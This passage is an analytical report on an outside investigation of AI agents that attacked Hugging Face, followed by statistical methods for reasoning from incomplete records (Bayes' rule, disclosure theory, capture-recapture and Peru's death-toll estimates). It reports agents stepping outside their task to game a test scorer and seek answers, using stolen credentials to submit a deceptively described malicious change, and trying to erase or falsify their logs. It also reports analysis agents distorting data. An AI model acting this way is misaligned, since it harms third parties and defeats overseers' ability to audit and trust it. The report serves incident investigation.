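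Agents also tried to erase earlier entries. Wijk and colleagues found no case where this worked, but a successful attempt might have left nothing to find. They argue that the attempts they saw were crude, far from an erasure that leaves no trace, and that they would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This argument is reasonable, but it still relies on an absence of evidence.

### Using a participant to read the evidence

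The three researchers would have needed more than seven years to read all the transcripts at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, even if the average transcript was only a million tokens long. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the other 95 percent ran on an unreleased research model.

The researchers needed OpenAI's help with the analysis too. OpenAI's filters against hacking requests interfered at first, so the company gave them a version of the model without the filters. It also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the third visit. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers could check only parts of them.

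Some of the errors they caught were serious. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

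Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. Cotra told Axios that the researchers did not think it had, though Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* adds that there is no way to confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so much on AI.

This weakens some findings much more than others. A quotation from the board is easy to verify once found, and a text search can establish how many agents mentioned Hugging Face. But a finding that something rarely happened depends entirely on how reliable the reader was. The analysis agents found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and little reasoning about how to hide from people. A careless or sympathetic reader could get either result wrong, although the first reflects badly on the agents and the second rather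 well.

Investigators could test a model's reading of the transcripts by planting known examples among them and counting how many it finds. They could also repeat the most important searches with a model from another developer. If the transcripts are too sensitive to share outside the company, a model with public weights could run on the company's own computers. Neither check would catch every error, but both would be cheap compared with the $400,000 in credits that the team used.

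The researchers also had no access to the main model. OpenAI had locked its weights by 23 July, almost a week before the agreement, and later told the team that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, so its own researchers could not use it either. Locking up a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution, but it meant the team could not rerun an agent from just before it joined the attack, or change its instructions to see whether it would stop. The team could therefore describe the reasons that agents wrote down, but could not test whether those reasons affected what the agents did.

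### What OpenAI could change before publication

OpenAI commented on the drafts in several rounds between 2 and 24 August. It made redactions and gave other feedback, which led the researchers to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They do not list these edits, so a reader can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects the evidence or a request from the company.

The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the researchers paraphrased many of the others. The agents wrote in a compressed and sometimes obscure style, so paraphrasing requires considerable interpretation. The team left out at least one passage because it was not sure enough of the meaning to paraphrase it.

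Most of the other redactions concern quantities, such as how large the agents' budgets were. But OpenAI also removed some of the context on how it had trained and used the main model, which bears more directly on the cause of the attack. OpenAI gives part of this context in its own report, published the same day. It says that it had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that the training overlapped with the period when agents had the unintended message board and internet access. This suggests that the model may have learned in training to do what it did in July. One OpenAI employee had told the outside researchers that agents had learned to collaborate in some settings, but the terms of their investigation did not let them pursue this.

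The researchers acknowledge that concern about future access affected some of their judgement calls, but they do not say which passages it changed.

### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside researchers have each published an account. The accounts agree on the broad sequence of events, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies for some technical details of the break-in and OpenAI used their work in its report. The best-corroborated facts are those supported by two separate sets of logs, such as the end of the agents' access on 13 July, which appears in both Hugging Face's account and the transcripts.

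Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and suggested that they might not have considered this cheating. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face could see what agents did on its servers but not what they wrote to themselves.

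Agents often wrote in their transcripts that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part, but this was rare. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the analysis classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in answers or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and answers or transcripts were the main reason for about 30. The team did not have time to check these classifications closely. If the classifications are roughly right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

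OpenAI's later description of the attack, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to the outside report's. It calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. OpenAI's technical report still puts more weight than the outside report does on agents searching for useful datasets and solutions.

A smaller disagreement concerns the stolen credentials. OpenAI says that an agent found 14 on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues say that it quickly found two that worked. Perhaps the other 12 had expired, or the agent found them later. Nobody has reconciled the figures in public. OpenAI read several drafts of the outside team's report, but the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the terms of its investigation excluded checking the company's claims.

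### Was this an independent investigation?

OpenAI controlled the inquiry's scope, the investigators' access and much of the publication, so the inquiry was not fully independent. Critics have objected that the company still gets credit for allowing an outside inquiry. They also point out that three people had six days to investigate an attack involving hundreds of agents, and that the team had no time to read the results of several of its searches.

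The outside investigation's narrow scope did the most harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. These include some of the most important facts about how the attack could have been prevented, which the public knows because OpenAI candidly disclosed them. But no outsider has published a check on whether the list is complete, who saw each warning, or why the staff on call in June let the test continue.

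The researchers had good reason to continue even after they realised how much of the story lay outside the period they examined. Withdrawing would have kept their names off a limited inquiry, but it would also have left the public with only the companies' accounts. Readers would probably not have learned that agents had falsified their records, or how little of the activity OpenAI's first selection covered.

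Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement on similar grounds. They say that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming during an unusually busy period, and that the exercise sets an excellent precedent. The first claim is convincing because they arrived nine days after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, while engineers still remembered what they had done and the company was still assembling the data. If there had first been a dispute over a subpoena, the inquiry might have started months later.

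The investigation is more doubtful as a precedent. The final set of transcripts was good because OpenAI agreed to two further visits. Another company could follow this example but allow only the first visit, and its report would be truthful but based on about 30 percent of the relevant activity. Terms worth copying would include a simple rule, set at the start, for selecting transcripts, a test of completeness before anyone drafts conclusions, and a right to return if the test fails. A board with legal powers could arrive just as early if companies had to notify it immediately.

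A second inquiry could still answer many of the questions this one left out. OpenAI encrypted the main model but did not say it had deleted it, and it says it preserved the storage from the June server. Investigators with access to both could read the earlier messages and test how the behaviour arose. Since California sued in November, OpenAI presumably has a legal duty to keep evidence relevant to that case, but that duty does not require it to give safety investigators access.

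## What can be concluded from an incomplete record

Some records of the Hugging Face attack will probably stay missing even if there is a second inquiry. Most investigators have to reach conclusions without all the evidence. A gap in the records can be evidence of misconduct, but only if an innocent company would be much less likely to have the same gap. Investigators can sometimes estimate how many events are missing from the surviving records.

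### When a gap suggests misconduct

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change the probability of a claim. Suppose 20 of 100 companies under investigation have committed misconduct, and records are missing at 60 percent of the guilty companies and 10 percent of the innocent ones. Then 12 guilty companies and 8 innocent ones have missing records. If an investigator knows only that a company has missing records, the probability that it is guilty is 12 in 20, or 60 percent, up from 20 percent.

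Now suppose that routine deletion leaves gaps in the records of half the innocent companies. Then 40 innocent companies have gaps, and the probability that a company with a gap is guilty is 12 in 52, or about 23 percent. A gap therefore gives the investigator almost no information. Even if all 20 guilty companies had gaps, the probability would be only 20 in 60, or 33 percent.

The general formula is simplest in terms of odds:

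odds after finding a gap = odds before × (chance of a gap if guilty ÷ chance of a gap if innocent)

A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. In the first example, a gap is six times as likely for a guilty company as for an innocent one, so the odds become 6 to 4. In the second, it is only 1.2 times as likely, so the odds become 1.2 to 4.

A firm retention rule makes a later gap stronger evidence of guilt because fewer innocent companies lose records. If a rule cut losses among innocent companies to 2 percent, the same gap would raise the probability of guilt to 88 percent. The rule therefore helps investigators even when a company breaks it. It also lets honest companies show their honesty by keeping complete records. In the first example, 72 innocent companies and 8 guilty ones have complete records, so a complete record lowers the probability of guilt to 10 percent before anyone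 reads it.

Investigators rarely know these percentages. They can estimate the innocent rate by checking how often the company lost similar records in ordinary weeks. The guilty rate is harder to estimate because nobody can count the concealments that succeeded. The starting probability may be little more than a guess, and it greatly affects the result. If 2 percent of companies were guilty to begin with, the gap in the first example would raise the probability to just 11 percent. An investigator should therefore give the result for several starting probabilities.

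An investigator also has to avoid counting the same loss twice. Two unrelated gaps, each six times as likely if the company is guilty as if it is innocent, would raise the probability of guilt from 20 to 90 percent. But if one failed disk caused both gaps, the second adds no evidence. The boundaries of a gap matter too. A deletion schedule usually removes everything before a certain date, so it would not explain why a log lacks only the three hours of an attack.

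A federal court normally needs proof of intent before it tells a jury to assume that lost electronic records were damaging. An investigator can take missing records into account without assuming the worst.

### When silence is bad news

Sometimes the company still has the record but declines to show it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can choose which facts about a product to reveal, and concludes that buyers will expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

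Suppose a company's log shows how long its staff took to respond to an alert about an escaped agent. Outsiders know only that the delay was a whole number of hours from 0 to 10, each equally likely. If the company says nothing, they might assume the average, 5 hours. But then any company with a shorter delay would publish its log. Outsiders would realise that the silent companies had delays of 5 to 10 hours, and would assume 7.5 hours instead. Companies with delays of 5, 6 or 7 hours would then publish too. This continues until only a company with a 10-hour delay has no reason to publish, so outsiders can take silence to mean 10 hours.

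The argument holds only if the company can prove its delay, publishing costs it nothing and everyone knows it has the log. In practice, companies often keep quiet without anyone assuming the worst. Dye (1985) suggested in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that this can happen because outsiders may not know whether the company has any evidence to disclose.

Suppose there are 22 companies. Half have lost their logs by accident, and their delays average 5 hours. The other 11 have their logs, with one company at each delay from 0 to 10 hours. The five with delays of 6 hours or more can withhold their logs and pass as companies that lost them. The average delay among the 16 companies without logs to show is then just under 6 hours, so a sensible outsider would assume that figure for each of them. For the company with a 10-hour delay, that estimate is about four hours too low.

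*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same problem for tests that are occasionally inconclusive. The seller of a poor product can stay silent, and buyers can't tell whether the test went badly or was inconclusive. An AI developer could do the same after its model fails a safety test.

A retention rule would help here too. If only one company in 12 had lost its log, outsiders would take silence to mean about 8 hours. A timestamped hash held by a third party would be better, because it would show that the company had a log on a particular date. The company could then claim that it had since lost the log, but not that it never had one.

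Dye's argument concerns information that a company could release without affecting its future earnings. An agent's transcripts often contain trade secrets, so a developer may have good reason to withhold even a favourable one. An investigator can test this explanation by offering to read the transcript confidentially. If the developer still refuses, protecting trade secrets is a less convincing explanation.

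### Estimating what two logs missed

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back and later catching some more. If a quarter of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, and it also works with lists of events.

Suppose a company's log contains 80 intrusions and the victim's log contains 60, with 40 in both. The company's log then contains two thirds of the intrusions in the victim's log. If it also contains two thirds of all intrusions, the total is 120. The two logs together contain 100 different intrusions, so about 20 are in neither.

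Ball, Asher and colleagues (2003), in *How many Peruvians have died?*, derive the formula. Let *N* be the unknown total, *A* and *B* the lengths of the two lists, and *M* the number of events on both. An event has a probability of *A*/*N* of being on the first list and *B*/*N* of being on the second. If the lists are independent, its probability of being on both is the product of these, which should equal *M*/*N*. This gives

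*N* = *A* × *B* / *M*

or 80 × 60 / 40 = 120 in the example.

Random losses make this estimate less precise but do not bias it. If the company lost a random half of its log, about 40 events would remain, 20 of them also in the victim's log, and the estimate would still be 40 × 60 / 20 = 120. Selective deletion can bias it. If the company deleted the 40 events that the victim had not recorded, all 40 remaining events would also be in the victim's log, so the estimate would fall to 60 and the victim's log would look complete. An investigator should therefore secure the company's log before the company sees the victim's.

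Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. An attack that crashes a server is likely to appear in both logs, while a quiet one may appear in neither. If the company and the victim monitor different kinds of attack, an event in one log can be less likely to appear in the other. Throughout the table, the true total is 120 and the logs contain 80 and 60 events.

| Relationship between the logs | Events in both | Estimated total | Estimated number in neither | True number in neither |
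|---|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to record the same events | 50 | 96 | 6 | 30 |
| They are independent | 40 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| They tend to record different events | 30 | 160 | 50 | 10 |

When the logs tend to record the same events, the record looks more complete than it is. This is probably the more common problem for AI incidents, because everyone is more likely to notice a conspicuous attack.

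An investigator can reduce the bias by estimating different kinds of event separately. Suppose there were 100 noisy attacks and 100 quiet ones, and each of two logs independently caught 80 of the noisy attacks and 20 of the quiet ones. She would expect 64 noisy attacks and 4 quiet ones to appear in both. Combining them would give an estimate of 100 × 100 / 68, or 147 attacks instead of 200, while separating them would give 100 of each kind. But the estimate for the quiet attacks depends on only four matches. If by chance she found two, she would estimate 200 quiet attacks instead of 100.

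Matching errors matter for the same reason. In the original example, if unsynchronised clocks led her to miss five of the 40 matches, the estimate would rise from 120 to 137. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the ways the lists depend on each other, but adding lists will not reveal a type of event that none of them could record. The same limit applied to the outside researchers' sample of messages at OpenAI.

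### Counting the dead in Peru

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used capture-recapture to estimate how many people died in the country's internal armed conflict between 1980 and 2000, fought mainly between the state and Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. Two teams of staff separately matched named victims across six databases and agreed on 94 percent of their decisions. The statisticians reduced the six databases to three lists.

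The lists contained 24,692 different deaths. Ball and colleagues estimated that the true number was 69,280, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 61,007 to 77,552. Figures from before the commission ranged from 23,000 to 35,000 and did not correct for undocumented deaths. Most of the victims were poor people in remote rural areas, whose deaths people in Lima were least likely to hear about.

The estimate also changed who appeared to have killed the most people. Counting the available records gives 11,564 deaths attributed to the state and 9,243 to Shining Path, but the estimates were 20,458 and 31,331. Human rights groups had concentrated on abuses by the state, so 95 percent of the documented Shining Path killings appeared only in the commission's own list.

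Because the lists hardly overlapped on Shining Path's killings, the statisticians could not estimate their number directly. Instead, they estimated the deaths caused by the state and Shining Path together, then subtracted their estimate for the state. Any error in either estimate therefore affected the result for Shining Path.

The economist Silvio Rendón thought the method exaggerated the death toll. In *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties* (2012) he estimated about 28,000 deaths. In 2019 he published a new estimate of 48,000 and concluded that the state had killed more people than Shining Path. This time he estimated Shining Path's killings directly rather than by subtraction. The commission's statisticians had divided the country into 59 areas, and he made direct estimates for the nine where the lists overlapped enough, then extrapolated to the rest. But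 a large overlap is a sign that few deaths went undocumented, so those nine areas were likely to give too low a figure for the country.

In 2019, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, whose researchers had worked on the original estimate, published *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru*, which combines the older data with a later government survey of victims. After the statisticians filled in missing information about perpetrators, 4,340 Shining Path killings were in both sources, 6,294 only in the older data and 9,002 only in the survey. These add up to 19,636 documented killings, more than Rendón's estimate of 18,341 for documented and undocumented killings together.

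This objection is powerful if HRDAG matched the names correctly. If it missed many duplicates, the documented count is too high. HRDAG thinks this is unlikely, because one version of Rendón's estimate would require 63 percent more matches than HRDAG found. Rendón rejected the criticism in a reply.

The two-list formula gives an estimate of 13,055 more Shining Path killings that appear in neither source, for a total of 32,691. HRDAG presents this only as a rough indication, because the sources were not independent and some victims were much more likely than others to be listed.

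Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, used seven lists and a model that allows for such differences between victims. Their lists named 34,962 people, already more than Rendón's 2012 estimate. One of them subdivided the regions using his knowledge of the conflict. The other two ran the calculations and did not show him the results, so that the results could not influence where he drew the boundaries. An AI investigator could take the same precaution when sorting incidents into categories.

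They produced two estimates because the result depended on an assumption about how likely the lists were to include any given death. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) later applied another method to the Peruvian data and came close to the commission's figure.

| Estimate | Deaths | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, 2003 | 69,280 | 61,007 to 77,552 |
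| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, assuming somewhat fuller lists | 58,234 | 56,741 to 61,289 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, with a weaker assumption | 65,958 | 61,462 to 75,387 |
| *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, under one set of assumptions | 69,970 | 64,528 to 75,413 |

The two intervals from 2019 do not overlap, although they come from the same data and model. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that its own assumption is wrong, so a reader who saw only the first would think the death toll is much more certain than it is.

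The conclusion that Shining Path killed more people than the state is better supported. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues put its probability at practically 100 percent under one assumption and 89.7 percent under the other. But all three researchers had worked on the 2003 estimate, so their analysis was not an independent check.

### Grading the findings

Ball and colleagues concluded that Shining Path had killed significantly more people than the state in Peru as a whole, but they wrote that it was "not possible to assert" this for Ayacucho, the worst-affected department. A report on an AI failure should show such differences in confidence by grading each important finding.

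| Grade | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Reliable evidence supports the finding and leaves no reasonable alternative | Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft without the door plug's four bolts |
| Probable | The evidence favours the finding, but an alternative remains plausible | Shining Path killed more people than the Peruvian state did |
| Not determinable | Investigators looked, but the available evidence could not settle the question | Who closed the door plug |
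| Not examined | Investigators did not look, or their terms of reference did not let them | How the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face arose in training |

Missing records usually weaken a finding that something never happened more than a finding that it did. Suppose an investigator has 900 of 1,000 transcripts and confirms tampering by agents in nine of them. This establishes that tampering occurred at least nine times. The overall rate would be 0.9 percent if none of the missing transcripts contained tampering, and 10.9 percent if all of them did. She can report that range without assuming anything about the missing transcripts. To report a rate of about 1 percent, she has to assume that they resembled the others, so she should state that assumption and grade the finding as probable at best.

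A finding described as "probable" should include a number or range where possible, because readers interpret the word differently. Investigators should also be careful when combining several probable findings into one explanation. If an explanation has three independent steps and each is 90 percent likely, the whole explanation is only about 73 percent likely.

When an investigator cannot determine the answer to a question, she should name the record that would settle it and who holds or last held that record. This makes it harder to use that finding as an excuse for a poor search, and gives a later inquiry somewhere to start. She should use "not examined" only for questions nobody investigated. If she leaves those questions out, readers may assume that she looked and found nothing wrong.

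A company could benefit from destroying evidence if the most serious allegation is then graded "not determinable". Investigators should therefore report the loss of a record as a separate finding, including whether the record existed, when it disappeared and who could have deleted it. The chart of Arthur Andersen's waste paper could support such a finding.
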